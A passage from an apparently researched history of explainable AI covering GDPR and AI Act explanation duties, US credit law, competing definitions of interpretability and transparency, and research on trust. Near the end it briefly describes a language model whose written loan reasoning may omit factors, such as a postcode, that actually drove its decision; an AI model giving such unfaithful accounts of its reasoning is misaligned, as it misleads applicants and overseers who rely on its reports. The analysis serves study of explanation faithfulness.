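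The Court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed in 2017 with Chris Russell, after arguing that the law did not require them. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. A bank could not meet its duty to explain by sending a refused applicant all 10,801 numbers in its neural network.

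A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the customer's interest against the company's. Defendants scored by COMPAS had no such procedure. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

The procedure helps less with a model that its owner does not understand. The Court requires an account of what the company actually did, so a plausible explanation from an unfaithful post-hoc method should not be enough. But the press release does not include a standard for how faithful an explanation must be or a way to test it. The duty also still covers only solely automated decisions, though the Court interpreted that term broadly in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on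 it.

### Explicability as a condition of trust

While lawyers argued about the GDPR, the European Commission asked a group of 52 experts to write guidelines on AI ethics. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, named four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Floridi, who had helped argue that the GDPR contained no right to explanation, was a member of the group.

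Explicability is broader than explainability. The group said organisations should be open about what a system can do and what it is for, and should be able to explain its decisions, as far as possible, to the people affected. It argued that explicability is crucial for building and keeping users' trust, and that people cannot properly contest a decision without such information.

The second reason is stronger, because people clearly need to know the grounds of a decision in order to dispute them. The first depends on whether explanations make people trust AI, which experiments would have to show, and trusting a bad system is no benefit.

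The group accepted that some models would remain opaque. For these it recommended other safeguards, such as audits and records that let investigators trace what happened. It said that how much explanation a system needs should depend on the harm an error could do, so a parole decision requires more than a shopping recommendation. The guidelines were voluntary, as were the principles for explainable AI that the US standards agency NIST published two years later. The EU's AI Act later adopted the guidelines' vocabulary of trustworthy AI.

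### The AI Act's two duties

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for explaining a system to the organisation that uses it and for explaining a decision to the person affected. Both concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

Article 13 requires the company that develops the system, called the provider, to design it so that the organisation using it, called the deployer, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain the output. A bank that buys a scoring model would get this information, but its customers would not.

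Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a human makes the final decision. It does not clearly require an account of how the model reached its output, so a deployer might comply by explaining that a low score led to a refusal.

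Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, by October 2026.

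The amendment postponed Article 13, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts.

The status of Article 86 is less clear. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, explains that duties the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates, and Article 86 is one of these. People have therefore formally had the right to an explanation since August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed.

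The amended text, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, contains a further obstacle. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act binds its provider and deployer only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, a bank using a credit model today owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027, and perhaps not afterwards if it doesn't significantly change the model's design. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by August 2030 in any case. A court could still decide that Article 86 already has effect, since Annex III lists the systems it covers. Until one does, a European refused credit by an algorithm has a much stronger legal basis for seeking an explanation under the GDPR.

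### An older duty in American credit law

Amendments passed in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Within 30 days of receiving a complete application, a lender that refuses it must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to official guidance, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

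The duty applies whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated that a lender is not excused because its algorithm is too complex to explain. A lender that cannot identify the specific reasons for its decisions cannot lawfully use the algorithm to make them. European law has no rule as clear as this.

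However, the American notice gives the applicant less information. A lender can cite "late payments" without disclosing how much they counted or what would have changed the result, which the European court recommended disclosing.

| Duty | Who must explain | To whom | What they must explain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Lender | Refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | In force since the 1970s |
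| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the automated decision | Person whose data it used | Procedure and principles actually applied to their data | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | How to interpret and use the output | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not postponed, but practical effect doubtful |

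### Did the law cause the research?

Researchers often cite the GDPR as a reason for working on explainability, but the field was already active when the EU adopted the law in April 2016. Zeiler and Fergus, and Simonyan and colleagues, published methods for explaining image networks in 2013. The pneumonia study followed in 2015 and LIME in February 2016. The European Commission had proposed the GDPR in January 2012, so these researchers could have anticipated it, but they had other motives. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to improve their networks, and Caruana and colleagues worried about patients.

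Earlier laws had also required explanations but led to little research. Besides the 1976 American duty to explain, a French law of 1978 let people learn and contest the reasoning behind automated decisions, and an EU directive of 1995 gave them access to the "logic involved". In 2004, Lacave and Díez were surprised by how little research they could find on explaining AI systems.

A likely reason is that lenders at the time mostly used scorecards, which they could explain without new methods. The duties became difficult to meet only when organisations wanted to replace scorecards with opaque models. Law may therefore have mattered more after 2016, when the technical problem of explaining opaque models already existed. For example, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell designed their 2017 counterfactual explanations with the GDPR in mind.

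DARPA has a better claim to have spread the name "explainable AI". The term dates from 2004, but *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites a 2018 survey for the view that it became popular after DARPA published its ideas. This may partly reflect people relabelling work they were already doing. DARPA's first teams started in May 2017, the same month Lundberg and Lee first posted their paper on SHAP, so the programme cannot have led to the methods that became most widely used.

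The GDPR, the COMPAS investigation and DARPA's call came within five months of each other, so their later effects cannot be separated by date alone. The AI Act is easier to rule out as an original cause, because the Commission proposed it in 2021, when DARPA's four-year programme was ending.

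## How surveys define explainability, interpretability and transparency

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems whose output a deployer can interpret, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. Researchers disagree about what it takes to interpret or explain an AI system. Some use "explainability" and "interpretability" for the same property, some treat one as part of the other, and some treat them as separate, so a system can meet one definition but not another.

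### Interpretability as several ideas

In 2016 many machine learning papers called a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton reasoned that either researchers agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". After comparing the papers, he concluded that the term was ill-defined and covered several distinct ideas.

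He noticed that people ask for interpretability when a model's test score leaves out something they care about. An employer wants a hiring algorithm to be ethical and legal as well as accurate, but cannot easily turn ethics into a number that a training program can maximise. Other people want clues about causes, or confidence that the model will work in new conditions. A technique that helps with one of these aims may not help with the others.

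Lipton divided the techniques into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Transparency has three forms:

- Simulatability means that a person can grasp the whole model at once, or work through a prediction by hand in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
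- Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

A model can have one of these without the others. A model whose inputs are anonymous columns of numbers is not decomposable, even if its arithmetic is simple. Weights with a clear meaning can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

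This led him to reject the popular claim that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are always easier to understand than deep neural networks. He accepted the claim for algorithmic transparency, but a linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model also often needs inputs that engineers have processed so heavily that they mean little to a reader, while a network can often use nearly raw data, whose meaning is clear. Caruana's additive model of pneumonia risk avoided this trade-off, since it kept its original variables and was still as accurate as the alternatives.

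People have none of the three forms of transparency. They can explain their decisions afterwards, but Lipton points out that the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision. He cites evidence that admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A method designed to satisfy its audience could produce explanations that are just as plausible and misleading. He therefore wants anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its purpose and show evidence that the explanation achieves that purpose.

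### Goals that nobody can fully specify

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a commonly used definition, under which a system is interpretable if it is able "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This leaves open what counts as understandable, and most of the paper is about when people need explanations and how to test them.

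Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that many systems, such as machines that sort letters by postal code, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because the problem has been studied and the solutions tested thoroughly. Explanation becomes necessary when a system's builders cannot fully specify what they want from it. A lender may want fair decisions without being able to write down everything fairness requires. An engineer cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. A medical program may aim to control patients' cholesterol without considering whether they will follow the treatment. In such cases, an explanation can help people notice what the goal left out.

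Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the likely error in an uncertain estimate of a missile's position and allow for it, but they cannot do the same for a requirement that nobody thought to include.

The pneumonia project fits this argument well. Its models were built to predict deaths without accounting for the effect of treatment, and a readable rule about asthma revealed the omission. But the argument shows only that accuracy tests are not enough, not that an explanation will reveal what those tests miss. The project's doctors could make sense of the asthma rule, but they might have learned nothing from an equally clear rule about something unfamiliar.

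Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation has real users do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Researchers measure whether the explanations improve the results, and compare them with explanations written by people.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often without special expertise, a simpler task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change to produce a different output.
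- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules.

Tests without people are cheap, but they depend on tests with people. A short list of rules is good evidence of interpretability only if somebody has shown that shorter lists help readers. Craven and Shavlik lacked such evidence in the 1990s when they used the size of a decision tree to measure how easy it was to understand. The experiment with huskies and wolves was human-grounded, since students judged an artificial classifier that nobody intended to use.

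In 2017, researchers still did not know which stand-ins worked for which tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested building a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in each cell, then searching it for patterns. They admitted that the table would be expensive to build because every cell requires its own experiment.

### What people count as an explanation

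In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) objected that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to learn how people explain things to each other.

Miller's most important finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. Suppose somebody asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

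A refused loan applicant might have any of several foils in mind. She might wonder why the bank refused her rather than accepting her, why it accepted her neighbour but not her, or why it accepted her last year but not this year. To answer, the bank would have to compare her with a slightly different version of herself, her neighbour, or her earlier application. SHAP, which divides a score among a model's inputs, normally compares her with an average borrower, which does not directly answer any of these questions.

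Contrast can also make explaining easier. A program that labels a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" can cite the animal's six legs and ignore its eyes and wings.

Miller also found that explanations are selective. People rarely expect to hear every cause and usually settle for one or two. American refusal notices suit this habit because they typically give no more than four reasons. Explanations are also social, because people give them in conversation and adapt them to what they think the listener already knows. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands allowed some of this exchange, which a printed list of numbers does not. People also find causes more satisfying than probabilities. An applicant told that most people with her score default will still want to know what lowered her score.

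These findings describe what people ask for and accept, which may differ from what helps them make good decisions. Miller suggests that if a system is meant to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better.

Miller treats interpretability and explainability as synonyms. Both mean "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", a definition he takes from a 2017 survey by Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton. A system can provide this understanding by explaining its decisions or by making decisions that are easier to understand in the first place. Miller distinguishes both terms from justification, which shows why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how the system reached it. The explanations that Wick and Thompson reconstructed from textbook knowledge in 1989 were often closer to justifications in this sense.

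### Whether accuracy belongs in the definition

Gilpin and colleagues call it "fundamentally unethical" to give people a simplified description in order to increase their trust if they cannot understand its limitations. Their definition of explainability therefore requires an explanation to be both interpretable, meaning that people can understand it, and complete, meaning that it describes the system accurately enough to predict its behaviour in many situations. Under this definition, explainable models are always interpretable, but interpretable models are not always explainable.

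Because more complete explanations tend to be harder to interpret, Gilpin and colleagues recommend judging a method by a range of explanations, from the simplest to the most detailed. For example, a bank could give an applicant a one-sentence explanation and let her ask for more detail.

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, develop this into a more precise definition. They call a system explainable if its model is intrinsically interpretable, or if it comes with a separate explanation that is interpretable and faithful. They divide interpretability and faithfulness into narrower properties.

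| Property | Component | What the explanation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Clarity | Give a single rationale, which is similar for similar cases |
| Interpretability | Parsimony | Be compact |
| Fidelity | Completeness | Contain enough information to compute the output for a given input |
| Fidelity | Soundness | Be true to the model |

Fidelity was already one of the criteria for judging rules extracted from neural networks in 1995. The newer definition is useful because it identifies whether a bad explanation is incomplete or unsound. A lender's explanation is sound but incomplete if it gives an applicant only one of the five reasons for a decision, and unsound if it cites something the lender's model never used. However, Markus and colleagues found no good quantitative measure of clarity.

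In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI* (2020), Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues call an AI explainable to a given audience if it offers "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". The definition refers to an audience because the same explanation can help a developer and confuse a loan applicant. But it does not mention accuracy, so a lender could argue that a clear but false reason satisfies it. Elsewhere in the survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues associate explainability with "an accurate proxy of the decision maker", which would rule out such a reason.

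Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 papers and listed more than 30 properties that researchers had associated with explainability. The list includes both faithfulness and persuasiveness, the capacity to convince users to do certain things. These two conflict whenever a model is wrong, because a faithful explanation of a bad recommendation should make people less willing to follow it. The list is therefore a good record of what researchers have wanted, but no method could have every property on it.

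### Four relations between the two words

Lipton treats interpretability as the wider term, and explaining a model afterwards as one way to achieve it. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition is similarly wide, covering both explaining and presenting. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of surveys by Gesina Schwalbe and Bettina Finzel, also requires more for interpretability than for explanation. For a model to be interpretable, people must be able to explain its decisions and also understand its purpose.

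The American standards agency NIST treats explainability and interpretability as separate properties in its guidance on managing the risks of AI. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of the output in light of what the system is for. In NIST's summary, explainability concerns "how" a system made a decision and interpretability concerns "why". For example, a programmer may know how a program calculated a patient's risk score of 30%, and a doctor may know what the score means for treatment, without either knowing what the other knows. Broniatowski (2021) drew a similar distinction from experimental psychology in a report for NIST, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*.

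Other researchers assign the same two questions the other way round. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, write that explainability answers "why" by making a system's outputs understandable, and interpretability answers "how" by making its internal workings understandable. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) do the same in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*.

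The reversal is possible partly because "why" is ambiguous. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes "how come?" from "what for?". Planets are round because of physical processes, not for any purpose, but ball bearings are round because their designers had a use for round ones. NIST uses "why" to refer to an output's meaning and purpose, while Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use it to refer to what led to the output.

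| Relation | Source | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Miller | "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'" |
| Synonyms | Vilone and Longo, on usage in AI | "considered as synonyms within the general AI community" |
| Interpretability is part of explainability | Gilpin and colleagues | "interpretability alone is insufficient" |
| Interpretability is part of explainability | Markus and colleagues | "interpretable and faithful explanation" |
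| Interpretability is part of explainability | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Explainability is "a broader concept" |
| Explainability is part of interpretability | Lipton | "Post-hoc interpretability" |
| Explainability is part of interpretability | Doshi-Velez and Kim | "to explain or to present" |
| Explainability is part of interpretability | Schwalbe and Finzel | Decisions "can be explained" and purpose "can be understood" |
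| Separate properties | NIST | "distinct characteristics that support each other" |
| Separate properties | Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | "system's outputs" against "internal workings" |

Some of these placements are debatable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also call interpretability a passive characteristic of a model and explainability an active one, which suggests two separate properties. But in their glossary they define interpretability as the ability to explain, which sounds active.

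Surveys can also describe the same paper differently. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou, 2020) quotes Biran and Cotton as counting a system as interpretable if people can understand its operations "either through introspection or through a produced explanation". *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) reports that Biran and Cotton restrict interpretability to a model's internal operations, so that a system can justify its outputs without being interpretable. The two accounts are compatible if a justification reveals nothing about how the system operates. But someone who read only the first could come away with a different idea of whether explanations make a system interpretable than someone who read only the second.

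### Two meanings of transparency

Most of these surveys use "transparency" for a property of the model. Lipton contrasts it with opacity. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent "if by itself it is understandable", and Markus and colleagues follow them. Schwalbe and Finzel require that people can understand mechanistically how a transparent model behaves.

NIST defines transparency as how much "information about an AI system and its outputs" is available to the people who interact with it. This includes the training data, the intended uses, and who decided to deploy the system and when. An organisation can provide most of this information even if nobody understands the model.

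The bank from the start of this history could meet one definition of transparency and fail the other. If it publishes every parameter of its neural network, it is fairly open in NIST's sense, but the network is still not transparent in Lipton's. If it keeps its five rules secret, the rules are transparent in Lipton's sense, but the bank is not open in NIST's. If a law required "transparency" without specifying which kind, a company could therefore satisfy it by publishing documents nobody can use.

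Vilone and Longo list a third usage, in which transparency is the capacity of an explanation method to show how a system works even when the system behaves unexpectedly. Under this usage, a better explanation method could make a model more transparent even if nobody changed the model or disclosed anything more about it.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 70 surveys published up to the beginning of 2021 and described over 50 of them. The surveys overlapped considerably in how they classified methods, for example by whether a method explains one output or the whole model. For their own taxonomy, they still had to define about twenty basic terms, and they distinguished between words that other authors treat as equivalent. They defined a comprehensible system as one that is interpretable and also lets people explore or correct it. Paterakis and colleagues nevertheless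 cited them in 2025 as a source for using "comprehensibility" and "interpretability" interchangeably.

More recent papers still report disagreement over these terms. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) finds that authors often use interpretability, understandability and transparency as synonyms for explainability, even though the terms differ. Zhong wrote in *GFGE* (October 2026) that the terminology "remains inconsistent", with some authors separating explainability from interpretability and others using them interchangeably.

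The position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) calls the lack of definitions the field's main open challenge. It surveyed researchers and practitioners, whose 34 responses named 40 methods in six classes. Even the 24 mentions of feature attribution were spread over 16 methods. These results show that the field is fragmented, but not that it lacks a shared definition, since people can use different methods and still agree on what an explanation is.

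Some evidence suggests that practitioners share a common usage. In the interviews reported in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, 10 of 15 participants connected interpretability with understanding the model itself, including its internals. Participants generally saw explainability as the broader term, even when they accepted using the words interchangeably. That use of interpretability is close to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's, and it fits the name "mechanistic interpretability", the study of computations inside neural networks. But 15 people who work on language technology are a small and specialised sample, and NIST's definitions reverse this distinction. NIST is revising its framework, so its wording may change.

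### Three systems under the same definitions

The bank's five rules are the easiest case. An applicant can apply them in seconds, and each has a plain meaning, so the list is both simulatable and decomposable. It is also explainable by Markus and colleagues' definition, because an intrinsically interpretable model is automatically faithful to itself. The rules show how the bank reached its decision, but an applicant may still wonder why three years of credit history matter or what a score of four implies about her. This is a gap under NIST's definitions, and MYCIN's tetracycline rule had the same one.

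Now suppose the bank uses a forest of 500 decision trees, each of which applies ten yes-or-no tests to an applicant, and explains every decision with SHAP values. A full tree of this depth contains 1,023 tests, so the forest has about half a million. One prediction uses only 5,000 of them, but at two seconds each, working through those would still take a person nearly three hours. Lipton noticed that a model's total size and the work behind one prediction can differ greatly, but by either measure this forest is impractical for a person to simulate. Each test is easy to understand alone, so the forest is partly decomposable.

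The SHAP values account for the applicant's own score, but nobody could use them to compute her neighbour's. If completeness is read strictly, the forest is therefore not explainable by Markus and colleagues' definition. They probably intended a looser reading, because they count methods that explain single predictions as ways to achieve explainability. Even then, the bank would have to show that the values are sound, which depends partly on how SHAP filled in missing inputs.

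By Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definitions, the forest is explainable but not interpretable. They give SHAP as an example of an explainability method, but SHAP does not make the forest's internal workings understandable. By NIST's definitions, the forest is closer to being interpretable but not explainable. SHAP values do not represent the mechanism of the 500 trees, but they can help a user understand why the system made a particular prediction, which NIST lists as a way to address problems of interpretability.

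The last system is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it recommends a loan or a refusal. It has none of Lipton's three forms of transparency. Its written reasoning does not fit neatly under post-hoc explanation either, because the model generates text one piece at a time and each piece can depend on the text before it, so the reasoning can affect the decision. But the reasoning is not a full record of the computation. The applicant's postcode could influence the result, for example, even if the model wrote only about her debts.

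This is the only one of the three systems in which the model itself produces reasons, so it fits Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' main definition most literally. Markus and colleagues would ask whether those reasons are faithful. If people in Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests read the whole text before predicting the answer, they may succeed only because the last line practically states it. It would be better to change one fact about the applicant and ask people to predict the new answer from the old reasoning.

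| Definition | Five rules | Forest with SHAP values | Language model with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable (Lipton) | Yes | No | No |
| Explainable (Markus and colleagues) | Yes | For single outputs, if sound | Only if the reasoning is faithful |
| Explainable (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues) | Yes | Depends on the audience | Yes, read literally |
| Explainable (NIST) | Yes | Doubtful | No |
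| Interpretable (NIST) | Only with the purpose of the rules | Partly | Partly |
| Explainable (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka) | Yes | Yes | If the reasoning is accurate |
| Interpretable (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka) | Yes | No | No |

Because the definitions differ, a developer could choose one that its system meets. For example, a company could advertise a language model as explainable because it produces reasons for its answers, and a buyer might assume that somebody had checked those reasons against the model's behaviour.

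The definition that best fits European data protection law includes accuracy. The EU's highest court requires a concise and intelligible account of the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data, which corresponds to what Markus and colleagues call parsimony and soundness. The court does not require what they call completeness, since the counterfactual explanations it suggested would not let anyone compute a score. The language model's reasoning would satisfy the court only if it described what the system really did.

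Article 13 of the AI Act is harder to match to a definition. It refers to interpreting a system's output, so NIST's meaning of "interpret" is more plausible, and good instructions together with SHAP values might be enough. If the word meant understanding a model's internal workings, a bank could hardly use the forest at all.

### One definition or several

One argument for a single definition is that inconsistent terms make the literature hard to search. Markus and colleagues decided against a systematic literature review because the terms were too varied and ill-defined for a focused search. Gerlings and colleagues left "interpretable" out of their search terms, partly because usage had shifted and partly because they associated the word with technical methods. They found 221 articles and reviewed 64. Including the word would have produced a different set of articles and might have changed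 their conclusions about what the field studies. Most of the practitioners interviewed in 2025 also wanted common definitions.

Doshi-Velez and Kim add that research on fairness and privacy flourished once researchers had formal definitions. This is a good argument for precise definitions, but fairness ended up with more than one. In the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores, ProPublica and the company that developed them each used a precise measure of fairness, and the scores did well on only one. Precision made the disagreement easier to understand, but people still had to decide which measure mattered.

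Explainability probably needs several definitions because people need different kinds of explanation. A developer looking for faults may need a detailed account of the model's internals, while an applicant needs a short, accurate comparison between the decision she received and the one she hoped for. No single standard of completeness or simplicity suits both. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* recommends that researchers who propose a method define the concrete problem it is meant to solve, so that others can test whether it does. Lipton had asked for much the same ten years earlier.

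*Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) argues that the main barrier to consensus is the field's failure to look for the causal model that explanations should reflect. Such a model would help researchers reject false explanations. But people would still disagree about what makes an explanation good, because the model would not determine how many causes to mention to an applicant, or whether to compare her with her neighbour or with herself a year earlier.

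Researchers can manage with several definitions if each paper states which one it uses, but a company with a legal duty needs to know in advance which one a regulator will apply. For example, a bank that buys a forest of decision trees to score credit needs to know what "interpret" requires of it by December 2027, when Article 13 begins to apply to credit scoring.

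## How surveys define trust and related problems, and what experiments show

Surveys define explainability differently, but many give the same reason for wanting it: people will trust AI systems that can explain themselves. Trust was a major motive in the papers that Gerlings and colleagues reviewed. Most technical papers assumed that transparency may improve understanding, and that understanding increases trust. The Stanford researchers who surveyed physicians made a similar argument in 1981, as did the EU's expert group on AI in 2019.

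Researchers can test whether explanations make people more willing to rely on a system. Greater reliance is good only if the system is trustworthy, and much of the literature does not address whether it is. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 329 papers. It assigned 53 to explainability, transparency and interpretability, more than to any other theme, and 16 to theories and definitions of trust.

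### Two borrowed definitions

AI researchers have borrowed two older definitions of trust. In 1995 Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, writing about people in organisations, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. People who trust someone in this sense expect that person to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that person. In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See adapted the idea to automation, defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

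Lee and See distinguished this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. A loan officer may distrust a credit score and still follow it because she is short of time. They also thought that trust should match what the automation can do, and that more trust was therefore not always better.

Mayer and his colleagues' definition complicates the claim that explanations produce trust. If trust means accepting a risk without being able to check, an officer who can check the reasons for every recommendation needs less of it. In the philosophy thesis *Contextual Trust*, Kearns (2022) notes that the cybersecurity motto "never trust, always verify" treats checking as a substitute for trust. A good explanation might likewise make a system safer to use by giving people less to take on trust.

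Later surveys are often less careful. Afroogh and colleagues quote a definition of trust as people's willingness to accept AI, believe its suggestions, share tasks with it and support it. A company could increase all of these with advertising. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define trustworthiness as "the confidence of whether a model will act as intended", which describes a person's state of mind rather than the model. They add that any explainable model should certainly have this property. The classifier that used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies is a counterexample, because LIME explained it well enough for most people to see that it did not deserve trust.

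### Trusting a system to do something in particular

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) argues that people trust an AI system to do specific things, which it calls contracts. A contract might be to predict defaults correctly, to keep data private or to treat two groups equally. A person trusts a system with a contract if they believe it can keep the contract and they accept the risk that it will not. A loan officer risks lending to an applicant who defaults, and the applicant risks an undeserved refusal or a higher interest rate. Under this definition, there is no trust to measure when nothing is at stake, so Jacovi and colleagues object to experiments that simply ask people whether they trust a model on some trivial task.

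Even trust in a model's accuracy can depend on knowing when the model is right, as well as how often. Suppose a credit model is right about 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and the bank has equal numbers of each. Overall, the model is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. An explanation that revealed this pattern would not change the model's accuracy, but it would let a loan officer rely on the model for salaried applicants and disregard it for the others.

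A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted if this ability causes it. Jacovi and colleagues describe a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. The user may often be right, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but the trust is unwarranted because it would remain if somebody replaced the model with a bad one. They cite a study in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

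They propose a test based on this idea, in which researchers measure people's trust, change how good the model really is, and measure trust again. The more closely trust rises or falls with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. For example, an officer who trusts a good model because of its interface has about the right amount of trust, but only by luck. People misuse a system by relying on it too much when their trust exceeds its trustworthiness, and they fail to use a system that would have helped them when they trust it too little.

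People can acquire warranted trust without an explanation. Patients may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies or one who has a long record of correct diagnoses, and an AI system can likewise earn trust through well-designed tests. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on a system's reasoning "intrinsic" and trust based on its observed behaviour "extrinsic". Intrinsic trust requires the user to have some idea of what good reasoning looks like, so somebody who knows nothing about lending gains little from reading even a very simple credit model.

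They therefore revise the usual aim of explainability, arguing that explanations should make a system more trustworthy, increase people's trust in a system that deserves it, or increase their distrust of one that does not. Surveys rarely mention distrust as a goal.

### How reasons can raise trust and make decisions worse

Suppose a bank's network recommends decisions on 100 loan applications and is right about 80 of them. Loan officers make the final decisions. The bank then adds a fluent one-sentence explanation to every recommendation. A separate program writes these explanations from the applicant's file, without consulting the network. The officers might respond as follows.

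| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the network when it was right | 76 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Followed the network when it was wrong | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Followed the network overall | 88 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Correct final decisions | 84 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

The officers now trust the network more, and would probably say so on a questionnaire. The network hasn't changed, but the bank makes three more mistakes. The extra trust is also unwarranted, because the sentences would read just as well if the network were right only 60 times in 100.

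Faithful reasons could have the same effect. If officers take the presence of reasons as a sign that the network is competent, they will follow it more often, regardless of the reasons' content.

### Fairness, accountability and the other goals

Trustworthiness is one of nine goals for explainability that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues collected from the literature. They write that several authors consider it the primary aim, but their table lists few works that pursue it.

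| Goal | What researchers hope explanations will provide | Works listed |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Information that relates the model's output to the user's own decision | 111 |
| Transferability | Knowledge of where else the model will work | 50 |
| Accessibility | A way for non-experts to help improve the model | 31 |
| Confidence | Information about the model's robustness and stability | 15 |
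| Fairness | A view of biased data or biased relationships | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Confidence that the model will act as intended | 9 |
| Interactivity | A way for users to adjust and interact with the model | 8 |
| Causality | Clues to what causes what | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | A view of what personal information the model has captured | 1 |

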